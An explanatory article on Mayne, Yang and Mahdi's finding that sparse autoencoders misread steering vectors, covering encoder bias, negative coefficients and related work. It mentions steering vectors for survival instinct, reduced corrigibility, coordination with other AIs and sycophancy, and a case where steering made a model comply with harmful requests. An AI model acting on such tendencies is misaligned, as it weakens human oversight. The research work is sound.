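# Can sparse autoencoders explain steering vectors? The negative result of Mayne, Yang and Mahdi

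## What are steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, and why was one used on the other?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that breaks that state into a short list of parts, many of which match concepts people can name. Researchers often know that a steering vector works without knowing what is in it, so an obvious next step is to feed the vector to an SAE and read the list. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), at the University of Oxford, argued in *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* that this list is misleading. They gave two reasons: a steering vector is unlike the inputs the SAE is built for, and it can suppress some concepts, which the SAE cannot represent.

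### Steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called an activation. The activations discussed here come from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and writes to. Steering assumes that concepts and behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space. If so, adding a vector in a behaviour's direction to the activations should produce more of that behaviour, and subtracting it should produce less.

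The Oxford paper makes its vectors by Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a method from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The raw material is a set of multiple-choice questions. One of them, from a dataset on corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept changes to oneself), tells the model that its helpfulness will depend on the user's subscription tier, that it will be less helpful to free users, and asks whether it consents. Answer (A) consents and answer (B) refuses. Appending "(A)" to the question gives the positive prompt, which shows the target behaviour, and appending "(B)" gives the negative prompt. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activation at the answer letter, subtracts, and averages over the whole dataset:

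$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in\mathcal{D}} \left[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\right]$$

Here $p$ is a question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the two answer letters, $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of questions. The two prompts in a pair differ by a single letter, so subtracting their activations should cancel most of what they have in common. Averaging reduces the noise from individual questions. The corrigibility vector in the Oxford paper comes from 290 pairs of prompts, whereas an earlier method used one pair.

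Panickssery and colleagues steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activation at every token position after the user's prompt. On 50 held-out corrigibility questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. In the same test, steering had little effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding the vector was meant to raise the sycophancy score, but the score fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

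### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because the same number often goes up for unrelated inputs. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and so must store them as overlapping directions. An SAE is meant to undo this overlap by rewriting each activation as a sum of a small number of vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The SAE in the Oxford paper, for layer 14 of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, has 16,384 features, and a typical activation uses 173 of them.

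The computation has two steps. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of coefficients, one per feature, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ to give each feature a score, which is high when $x$ points in the direction the encoder has learned to associate with that feature. It then adds the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$, which shifts each score by a fixed amount. The activation function $\sigma$ determines which features count as active (its name does not refer to activation steering or to the activation $x$). Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's coefficient, adds up the results, and adds a constant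 vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts the matrices and biases so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ while few features are active at once.

The sign restriction comes from $\sigma$. The simplest choice, the ReLU, keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper behind the collection of SAEs from which the Oxford group took theirs, uses a stricter variant, the JumpReLU:

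$$\sigma(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta)$$

The step function $H$ equals 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is a positive threshold learned separately for each feature. With a threshold of 3, a score of 5 stays 5, while scores of 2 and −8 both become 0. Coefficients are therefore never negative, and a coefficient of 0 doesn't show how far below the threshold the score was.

Restricting features to non-negative values makes sense for ordinary activations, since a passage can be about weddings to some degree or not at all, but not to a negative degree. A steering vector, though, is a difference between activations, so it can contain less of a feature. It is also much smaller than the activations for which the encoder bias was tuned in training. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* that only some SAE architectures enforce the sign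 restriction, but ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs both do.

### Why decompose a steering vector?

Direct decomposition means giving the sparse autoencoder the steering vector $v$ in place of the activation $x$ and reading off the active features. If it worked, it would replace a list of opaque numbers with a description such as "a lot of agreement, some formality, a little software", which would help with several problems.

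One reason is that steering is erratic. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran CAA on 40 datasets with two chat models. They added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how strongly the model preferred the target answer at each strength, and fitted a line. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive when the vector has the intended effect. It varied widely between behaviours and between inputs for the same behaviour, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite effect on almost half of the inputs. One possible explanation they suggested for the behaviours that could not be steered is that the model may represent what people call one behaviour as several separate ones. They were interested in an unsupervised method for separating these, and an SAE is a natural candidate.

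Braun (2026) has since explained part of the puzzle with a simpler method than an SAE. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that, across 36 behaviour datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, steering is more reliable when the activation differences from individual prompt pairs point in similar directions. This helps predict which vectors will fail, but it doesn't identify the concepts mixed up in them.

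Steering vectors can also contain confounds. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B" stood for the target behaviour, which should have averaged out the effect of the letter. But the corrigibility vector still worked better on questions where the target answer was "B", and a vector for self-awareness worked better where it was "A". The subject matter of the questions can also affect the vector. Every corrigibility question is about changing how a language model behaves, so the vector may contain a fair amount of material about computing and language models that has nothing to do with accepting correction. With a trustworthy list of the vector's features, a researcher could identify these confounds and subtract them.

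Doing so might also make steering more precise. In September 2026, Hiramatsu and colleagues still described ordinary steering vectors as bundles of entangled concepts, and cited side effects reported in earlier work. Steering with a "happiness" vector made one model comply with harmful requests, and steering along a feature for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. The second example suggests that single features aren't automatically free of side effects. To address the entanglement, Hiramatsu and colleagues train a new SAE on activation differences.

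### Mixed results before the paper

The first serious attempt gave some grounds for optimism. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024), Conmy and Nanda reported experiments at Google DeepMind on GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model. They used SAEs with 131,072 features and acknowledged that the quality was not especially high, since most of the features were dead, meaning they never became active. They scored each vector on how often the steered model's text contained words from a target vocabulary, and on how much the vector damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Steering more strongly usually improves the first score and worsens the second, so they compared vectors across a range of strengths.

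Conmy and Nanda succeeded with an existing steering vector for anger. It was the activations for "Anger" minus those for "Calm", and it was added to prompts that begin "I think you're". They ran the SAE on the last token of "Anger" and looked at the feature with the largest coefficient, which made up 16% of the total. The examples that activated it most strongly were plainly about anger. Adding only that feature's direction made more of the completions angry than adding the full vector did, for the same amount of damage to the model.

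The results were worse for a wedding steering vector, which was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The SAE found wedding features, along with features for the word "constantly", for plurals, and for the blank spaces that pad the shorter prompt. When Conmy and Nanda kept only a hand-picked set of interpretable features from the positive prompt, the resulting vector steered much worse than the original. They got closer by running the SAE on each prompt separately and subtracting one output from the other. This vector did slightly better than the original when the vectors were very small or very large, and clearly worse in between.

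Conmy and Nanda then added features back to find out what the hand-picked set had lacked. Including the top three or five features active on the negative prompt but not on the positive one improved the vector drastically. Those features appeared to relate to the word "constantly" in the sentence being subtracted, and Conmy and Nanda did not know why removing them should matter so much. In hindsight this is the most suggestive result in the post, because the steering vector pushes these features down. The SAE was most useful for editing the original vector. Removing the directions of two blank-space features from that vector improved steering, and this doesn't require the SAE to reconstruct the vector.

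Conmy and Nanda got both good results by encoding ordinary activations rather than decomposing the steering vectors directly. They found the anger feature by encoding one activation, and reconstructed the wedding vector by encoding two and subtracting one result from the other. Each vector came from a single pair of prompts. A commenter on the post guessed that averaging over many pairs, as CAA does, would cancel more of the irrelevant features and leave a cleaner list. The reply was that the team had not tried it.

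In *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* (August 2024), Kharlapenko and co-authors tried direct decomposition on task vectors, which are closely related to steering vectors. A task vector is an average of activations from prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as "hot → cold" for antonyms. Adding it to a prompt with no examples can make the model carry out the task. The researchers passed task vectors for Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, through an SAE and used the reconstructions in place of the originals. The reconstructions had a much weaker effect on the model. The effect almost vanished for translating English words into Spanish, and the other tasks showed a similar pattern.

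The decomposition did preserve some of the task, since a single task-related feature, used alone, steered the antonym task almost as well as the full reconstruction. But such features were mostly hidden among others that are active on nearly any text. Kharlapenko and co-authors already suspected that this happened because averaging activations over prompts and tokens may produce a vector unlike anything in the SAE's training data, and SAEs aren't guaranteed to work on such inputs. They then repaired the decompositions with further optimisation. A follow-up post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, was an attempt to apply SAEs to steering vectors that other researchers had already studied.

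### The claim and its wording

By the autumn of 2024, people working on the problem knew that reconstructions often lost the steering effect, and at least one group suspected a cause. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi tried to explain the failure. They posted their preprint on 13 November 2024 and presented it at two workshops of that year's NeurIPS machine-learning conference, one on interpretable AI and one on interventions in foundation models.

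The abstracts of the different versions give the same two reasons but differ in how much they conclude from them. In the preprint and the version for the interpretable AI workshop, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi write that the problems "hinder the direct use of SAEs" for interpreting steering vectors. In the version for the Foundation Model Interventions workshop, they write that the same problems "fundamentally limit the direct use of SAEs". The strongest wording is in another abstract on the NeurIPS website, also titled *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, which omits "direct" and states that the two reasons "fundamentally limit the application of SAEs to interpret steering vectors".

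That missing word matters more than "fundamentally" does. Direct use means putting the steering vector itself into the encoder. "Application" would also cover encoding the two prompts separately, or removing an unwanted feature's direction from a vector, which Conmy and Nanda had already done with some success. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi end even their most strongly worded abstract by promising to discuss ways around the problem, so they can hardly have meant that no application could work, and it is fairer to judge the paper by the narrower wording.

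## Why does the autoencoder return almost the same features for a steering vector as for a vector of zeros?

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi tested direct decomposition on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The main example in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* is corrigibility. They used 290 contrastive prompt pairs to make the steering vectors and another 50 to test them. They extracted vectors at different layers and compared their steerability on the 50 test pairs. Steerability, the slope that Tan and colleagues use to measure a vector's effect, was highest at layer 14, so they decomposed the layer 14 vector with the Gemma Scope SAE for that layer.

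### What the encoder does with a short vector

For each feature $i$, the encoder computes a score from the steering vector $v$:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot v + b_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's row of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ is its entry in the encoder bias. The steering vector affects only the dot product, since the bias is the same for every input.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi made a steering vector for each of the seven behaviours in the original CAA paper. All seven were far shorter than layer 14 activations on 200,000 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. A shorter vector gives smaller dot products, so the bias has much more influence than it normally does, and a feature with a large positive bias can be active whatever the vector contains.

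To isolate this effect, they ran the encoder on a vector of zeros. Its dot product with every $w_i$ is zero, so only the bias can make a feature active. The table shows the six features that rank in the top five by coefficient for the zero vector, the corrigibility vector, or both. The last column gives the difference between the two coefficients, which is the steering vector's own contribution.

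| Feature | Zero vector | Corrigibility vector | Steering vector's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 89.06 | 95.04 | +5.98 |
| 15603 | 35.94 | 36.34 | +0.40 |
| 7589 | 19.80 | 18.89 | −0.91 |
| 15471 | 11.84 | at most 11.35 | at most −0.49 |
| 2350 | 10.74 | 11.35 | +0.61 |
| 12695 | at most 10.74 | 22.64 | at least +11.90 |

(The bounds are for features outside one of the top fives, whose coefficients can't exceed the fifth-largest.)

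Feature 4888 has by far the largest coefficient in the corrigibility column, but the autoencoder produces about 94% of that coefficient even for a vector of zeros. The coefficient's size therefore doesn't show that the feature is a large part of corrigibility.

The other six behaviours give much the same picture. Features 4888 and 15603 come first and second every time, with coefficients close to the zero vector's:

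| Vector | Feature 4888 | Feature 15603 | Top-five features missing from the zero vector's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 89.06 | 35.94 | |
| Sycophancy | 90.90 | 36.69 | none |
| Survival instinct | 91.37 | 36.46 | none |
| Coordination with other AIs | 90.59 | 34.35 | 9956 (12.24) |
| Corrigibility | 95.04 | 36.34 | 12695 (22.64) |
| Hallucination | 81.73 | 32.63 | 8841 (12.27), 9956 (11.87) |
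| Myopic reward | 99.70 | 41.11 | 4107 (28.95) |
| Refusal | 101.77 | 41.35 | 7655 (16.05), 10520 (13.15) |

### Does anything of the steering vector survive?

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi write in a table caption that the decomposition "only reflects the encoder bias", but in the main text that it "primarily reflects" it. Their numbers support "primarily". The corrigibility vector contributes at least 11.90 to feature 12695, about twice what it contributes to feature 4888. The vector for myopic reward, the tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, contributes at least 18.21 to feature 4107. For five of the seven behaviours, the steering vector's top five features include at least one that isn't in the zero vector's top five.

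So the list contains some information about the steering vector, but sorting by coefficient makes it hard to find. Subtracting the zero vector's coefficients would reveal only some of it, because a short steering vector may contribute to a feature with a strongly negative bias and still leave the feature's score below the threshold. The feature then appears on neither list.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi also don't say which concepts the surviving features represent, so feature 12695 could be about accepting correction or about the computing vocabulary that fills the corrigibility questions. The published comparison covers only the top five features, whereas an ordinary activation has 173 active features. The steering vectors may differ more from the zero vector and from one another in the lower-ranked features, where the biases are smaller.

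### Why the bias is so large

If length were the whole problem, the solution would be to multiply the steering vector by a constant until it is as long as an ordinary activation. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi argue that this fails because of what they call default components, the parts of an activation that are present whatever the prompt says. Suppose that an ordinary activation is $x = m + u$, where $m$ is the default component and $u$ is the part that depends on the text. The score of feature $i$ is then

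$$z_i = w_i \cdot u + (w_i \cdot m + b_i)$$

They found that the average scores on ordinary text are all close to zero, so the bias roughly cancels the default component in the bracket. For example, activations on random prompts from The Pile are strongly negative in the direction of feature 4888, and a large positive bias brings the average score back to about zero, leaving the part that depends on the text.

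Every activation shares a large component $m$, and the bias $b_i$ cancels its effect on the score. A CAA vector is the difference between two sets of activations, so subtraction removes $m$, but the autoencoder still adds the bias. The score becomes $w_i \cdot v + b_i$, with nothing to offset $b_i$. The bias is therefore large because $m$ is large, and the steering vector is short because $m$ has been subtracted.

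The way Google DeepMind built the SAE helps to explain the large biases. During training, as *Gemma Scope* describes, the encoder received the activation divided by a constant $C$, with the decoder's constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ subtracted. After training, the team folded both steps into the released parameters, which changed the encoder bias to

$$b'_{\text{enc}} = C\,b_{\text{enc}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}$$

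Giving the released SAE a vector of zeros is therefore equivalent to giving the original encoder $-b_{\text{dec}}$, which is not an empty input. This slightly complicates Mayne, Yang and Mahdi's claim that the true coefficients of a zero vector are all zero. The claim is right if the coefficients are meant to list the concepts in the vector. But with every coefficient at zero, the decoder would output $b_{\text{dec}}$ and not a vector of zeros, so some features have to be active to reconstruct the input correctly. The SAE may reconstruct the zero vector reasonably well even though the active features are useless as a description of what is in it.

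The plot of default components shows a bias of 86.20 for feature 4888, but the zero vector's coefficient for that feature is 89.06. The two should be equal, because the JumpReLU leaves any score above the threshold unchanged. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi don't explain the gap, which is about 3% and too small to affect the argument.

Subtraction may leave some of the default component behind. The paper cited for the idea that subtraction removes it is *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, Dey and colleagues, 2024), which is about making models less toxic. Its method also subtracts non-toxic activations from paired toxic ones, but then projects out the largest direction left in the differences to eliminate the effect of the shared mean. In the Oxford results, little of the default component survives along feature 4888. The seven steering vectors contribute between −7.33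 and +12.71 to that feature's score, compared with an average of nearly −90 for ordinary activations.

More recent work confirms that a few directions can account for much of an activation's size. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied extremely large values in a few dimensions of a model's activations. Earlier research had found that these values are mostly independent of the input. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, 78% of the variance in activations lies along a single direction. This supports the default-component explanation only indirectly, because variance measures spread around the average, and a component identical in every activation would add nothing to it.

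### Why lengthening the vector does not help

Multiplying the steering vector by $\alpha$ multiplies its contribution but leaves the bias alone. For feature 4888 and the corrigibility vector, the score becomes

$$z_{4888} = 5.98\,\alpha + 89.06$$

At ten times the original length, the score is about 149. An ordinary activation would score around zero, so lengthening the vector makes it even less like an ordinary activation in this direction. Bringing the score down to zero would require $\alpha \approx -15$, which would reverse the vector and make it steer against corrigibility.

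The hallucination vector is an exception. It contributes −7.33 to feature 4888, so making it about 12 times longer would bring that feature's score to zero, and feature 15603 would reach zero at a factor of about 11. But lengthening the vector can't add a component that it lacks. The effect on each score depends on which way the vector happens to point, and the same scaling would raise the score of feature 7589 from about 22 to about 44.

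Lengthening the steering vector makes the bias matter less relative to the vector's own contribution. At ten times the length, feature 12695 would go from 22.64 to at least 130, while feature 15603 would only reach about 40, so the list would change order and reflect more of the steering vector. With enough scaling the biases would hardly matter, but every feature with even a slightly positive dot product would be above its threshold, and the list would no longer be short. At moderate lengths, the feature activations mix the vector's contribution with the uncancelled bias, and the two are hard to tell apart.

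### An autoencoder trained on a different model

The experiment has another mismatch, whose effect Mayne, Yang and Mahdi don't isolate. The steering vectors came from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, but the *Gemma Scope* team trained all its SAEs for this size of model on the base version. This can't explain the zero-vector result, because a vector of zeros is the same in both models and its decomposition depends only on the SAE. But the mismatch could distort the part of the feature list that does come from the steering vector, and the SAE's biases may cancel the tuned model's default component less exactly than the base model's.

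Using a base-model SAE in this way is common. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, trained an SAE on the GPT-4o base model and applied it to chat conversations with later versions. Most tests suggest that this works fairly well for ordinary activations. A common test replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much the model's loss (its prediction error) rises. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a Gemma Scope SAE raised the loss by 0.863 for the base Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 for the instruction-tuned version. That test used text from web pages, however, so it shows little about prompts in a chat format.

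*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the Oxford setting. It took Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 12 to 16 of Gemma 2 2B, trained copies of them further on chat data, and compared the two versions on the instruction-tuned model. At layer 14, the original SAE did slightly better on ordinary text. On the model's own responses, the loss was 0.299 without an SAE, 0.328 with the chat-trained copy and 0.478 with the original, so the original increased the loss about six times as much as the copy did. Yeo and colleagues considered this difference unimportant for their purposes because they selected features on prompts, not responses.

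They also measured how well each SAE reconstructs the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, and so is similar to a CAA vector. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original (1 means the same direction) was 0.86 for the base SAE and 0.98 for the chat-trained one, or angles of about 31 and 11 degrees. Their description doesn't make clear whether they encoded the difference itself or the activations used to compute it, so the high scores don't show that direct decomposition works. The scores do suggest that training on the base model makes an SAE somewhat less accurate at reconstructing the kind of direction used in steering.

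Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of the text from that of the model. They trained new SAEs on six base models, including Gemma 2 2B, and measured the share of the variance in activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised that share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better, even with a quarter as much training data. On tokens where the two models' activations differed a lot, the base SAEs often activated very different sets of features for each model. A label based on when a feature is active in the base model may therefore not fit the chat model.

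The depth of the layer may also matter. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, base-trained and instruction-trained SAEs performed almost identically except at the deepest layer. Layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B is near the middle of its 26 layers. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method for instruction-tuned models. On a small Llama model, 21.1% of the features it produced were high-quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for the two methods it was compared with.

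None of these differences is nearly large enough to explain why the coefficients barely change when zeros replace the steering vector. The mismatch matters more for interpreting features such as 12695, which the steering vector does affect. Gemma 2 9B would allow a direct check, since Gemma Scope includes SAEs for three layers in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

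## What happens to features that a steering vector pushes down?

Removing the encoder bias would not be enough to make direct decomposition work, because a sparse autoencoder also can't give a feature a negative coefficient. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi consider this the more fundamental challenge. Their argument starts from the way an SAE represents ordinary activations. For the positive and negative prompts of one contrastive pair, it gives

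$$x_+ = \sum_i f_i^+ d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + e_+ \qquad\qquad x_- = \sum_i f_i^- d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + e_-$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the coefficients $f_i^+$ and $f_i^-$ are zero or positive, and $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the parts that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Subtraction removes the constant vector:

$$x_+ - x_- = \sum_i (f_i^+ - f_i^-)\,d_i + (e_+ - e_-)$$

The steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the positive and negative prompts. A feature with an average coefficient of 2 on the positive prompts and 9 on the negative prompts therefore has a coefficient of −7 in the steering vector. If the encoder's score for that feature is also negative, direct decomposition gives it a coefficient of 0, the same as a feature unrelated to the behaviour.

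Mayne, Yang and Mahdi write that the true decomposition must include negative coefficients. The algebra allows them but doesn't require them, since there would be none if every feature were at least as strong on the positive prompts as on the negative ones. But researchers also steer by subtracting $v$, which is the same as adding $-v$, and this flips the sign of every coefficient. So if $v$ had no negative coefficients, every nonzero coefficient of $-v$ would be negative.

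### How common are negative coefficients?

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi estimated the signs by running the SAE on the positive and negative prompts separately and comparing the results. For corrigibility, 51.2% of the features active on either type of prompt activated more strongly on the negative prompts.

They then made a similar comparison for all seven behaviours. They subtracted the coefficients within each pair, averaged the differences over the dataset, and took the 100 features with the largest averages in either direction. The last column of the table shows what the count would be if the positive and negative labels were swapped.

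| Behaviour | Negative coefficients among the top 100 | With labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 58 | 42 |
| Sycophancy | 56 | 44 |
| Hallucination | 55 | 45 |
| Myopic reward | 51 | 49 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 50 | 50 |
| Refusal | 47 | 53 |
| Survival instinct | 44 | 56 |

Of the 700 coefficients, 361 (about 52%) are negative. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi chose the cut-off of 100 features arbitrarily, but they got similar results with other cut-offs.

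These figures show that negative coefficients are common, but we should expect a share near half. Swapping the positive and negative labels flips every sign, so neither sign should dominate unless positive prompts generally activate more features or activate them more strongly. Purely random differences would also split about evenly, and ranking them would still produce a top 100. The even split is therefore weak evidence that any particular negative coefficient matters for the behaviour.

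The JumpReLU can also exaggerate small differences. The thresholds in this SAE range from 1.12 to 9.86, so if a feature's score rises slightly and crosses a threshold of 9, its coefficient jumps from 0 to 9.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi acknowledge that their method doesn't give a ground-truth decomposition. They still conclude that all the steering vectors "partially work by writing negatively in feature directions", which is a claim about what causes the change in behaviour. The paper doesn't test this claim by removing the negative coefficients and checking whether the remaining vector still steers the model. The best earlier evidence comes from Conmy and Nanda, who found, using a single pair of prompts, that their wedding vector worked much better when it included a few features from the negative prompt.

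### How a suppressed feature can make another one appear

Leaving out the negative coefficients would make the list of features incomplete, but the SAE can also add features that don't belong. The paper's example is a pair of features, 14004 and 3517, whose directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82, which puts them about 145 degrees apart (exact opposites would be 180).

Feature 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts and inactive on the positive ones. The steering vector has a strongly negative projection on this feature's direction, and the SAE gives the feature a coefficient of 0.00. Feature 3517 is rarely active on either type of prompt, yet the SAE gives it a positive coefficient. The two features' directions are nearly opposite, so a vector that points away from 14004 points roughly towards 3517. Someone reading the coefficients would conclude that the steering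 vector adds feature 3517, when the more natural interpretation is that it suppresses feature 14004.

A toy calculation shows how this works. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of −0.82, and suppose that the steering vector consists only of suppressing the first feature:

$$v = -5\,d_1$$

$$v\cdot d_1 = -5 \qquad\qquad v\cdot d_2 = (-5)(-0.82) = 4.1$$

An encoder that used these projections as its scores, with no bias and a low threshold, would give the first feature 0 and the second 4.1. The resulting list would contain only the wrong feature. The reconstruction would also be poor. The closest that any multiple of $d_2$ can get to $v$ is $4.1\,d_2$, and the part left over has length

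$$5\sqrt{1-0.82^2} \approx 2.86$$

or 57% of the length of $v$. The toy case treats each feature's encoder and decoder directions as equal, whereas a real SAE learns them separately, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates for features 14004 and 3517.

If the cosine similarity were exactly −1, $-5\,d_1$ and $5\,d_2$ would be the same vector, and there would be no geometric reason to prefer one description over the other. The main evidence that the steering vector suppresses feature 14004 is which feature is active on the prompts.

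Nearly opposite features are common in this model's SAEs, at least among the most frequently active ones. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma Scope features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Many come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two features to cover a single line. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the frequently active features from the activations and trained a new SAE, few such features appeared, which suggests that the original ones reflect something in the language model.

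The pairing may come from the ban on negative coefficients. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains it with a simple case in which all the data lie along one line, so a single quantity varies above and below a typical value. A single non-negative feature would have to measure that quantity from its minimum, and so would be active almost all the time, which the training penalty discourages. The penalty is lower if the decoder's constant vector includes the typical value, with one feature for upward deviations and another for downward ones. The pairs disappear when Dorrell allows signed coefficients.

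### Does the right interpretation depend on the prompt?

In an appendix, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi ask whether a steering vector can have a *global* interpretation, one that holds whatever activation the vector is added to. A *local* interpretation would hold only for activations with certain characteristics.

Suppose that feature A points one way along a line and feature B points exactly the other way. Positive positions on the line mean that A is active, and negative ones mean that B is. A steering vector that moves every activation 5 units towards A then has these effects:

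| Position before steering | Position after steering | Change in the features |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −3 | B falls from 8 to 3 |
| −2 | 3 | B falls from 2 to 0, and A rises from 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 7 | A rises from 2 to 7 |

The vector only suppresses B in the first row and only adds A in the last, so a list of features based on the vector alone can't be right for every prompt.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi suggest that the effect on the model's behaviour may also differ, but leave the question to future research. The answer depends on the model's later layers, which receive the activation and not the SAE's features. If they respond in proportion to the position on the line, moving 5 units has the same effect from any starting point, and only the description changes. But if having less of B affects them differently from having more of A, the vector does different things on different prompts. Its effect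 could also differ on prompts unlike the ones used to make it.

Later studies confirm that the effect of steering varies widely between inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. In Braun's 2026 follow-up, steering had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of inputs, depending on the type of prompt.

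We might see this if steering vectors had only local interpretations, but there are other possible explanations. For example, Tan and colleagues found an answer-letter confound, and Braun and colleagues concluded that some behaviours lack a coherent direction. To test the explanation based on opposed features, we would need to check whether an activation's position along the line predicts how steering affects it.

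Sun and colleagues have more direct evidence, although not from CAA vectors. They noticed that some of the opposed pairs in the middle layers seem to track the current topic of a text. A pair at layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether these directions affect the output, they had Gemma 2 2B continue a text with and without steering towards each feature in the pair. They then used a second language model to classify each continuation by which feature's examples it resembled.

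When the examples came from the same text, steering usually changed the judge's verdict as expected. For the most successful pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear. With examples from other texts, 53% to 80% were unclear. The same direction therefore seems to represent different concepts in different contexts, so a fixed label may not fit it. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that each direction has one abstract meaning that is hard to put into words. They also erased the activation's existing position along the pair before steering, so the experiment doesn't test whether suppressing one feature differs from adding the other.

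### What do signed coefficients change?

If the ban on negative coefficients causes these problems, one could train an SAE without it. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) modifies the TopK autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The modified version keeps the $k$ scores furthest from zero, along with their signs. Given scores of 5, 2, 1 and −8 and $k = 2$, TopK keeps 5 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps −8 and 5. One feature can then represent two opposite directions. In the paper's example, a single feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

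Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four small models. At most levels of sparsity, AbsTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the other two. The researchers also used SAE features to steer models towards safer behaviour. At layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 19.0 to 71.7, compared with 69.8 for JumpReLU. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 52.2 to 51.0 with AbsTopK and to 48.2 with JumpReLU. A difference-in-means vector, which is made from labelled examples much as a CAA vector is, scored 72.0 on HarmBench and 50.8 on MMLU. AbsTopK was about as good as this ordinary steering vector, but the researchers didn't use it to decompose one.

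The improvement in reconstruction may depend on how the SAEs are trained. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) found slightly larger errors with AbsTopK than with TopK, both on a small language model (0.177 against 0.166) and on a vision model. But on the language model, AbsTopK was more consistent between training runs. When they matched features between two runs, the sets of features active on the same input overlapped by 63% for AbsTopK and 40% for TopK.

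AbsTopK would not solve the bias problem. Its encoder still adds a bias to every score and always keeps $k$ of them, so a vector of zeros would activate the $k$ features whose biases are largest in absolute value.

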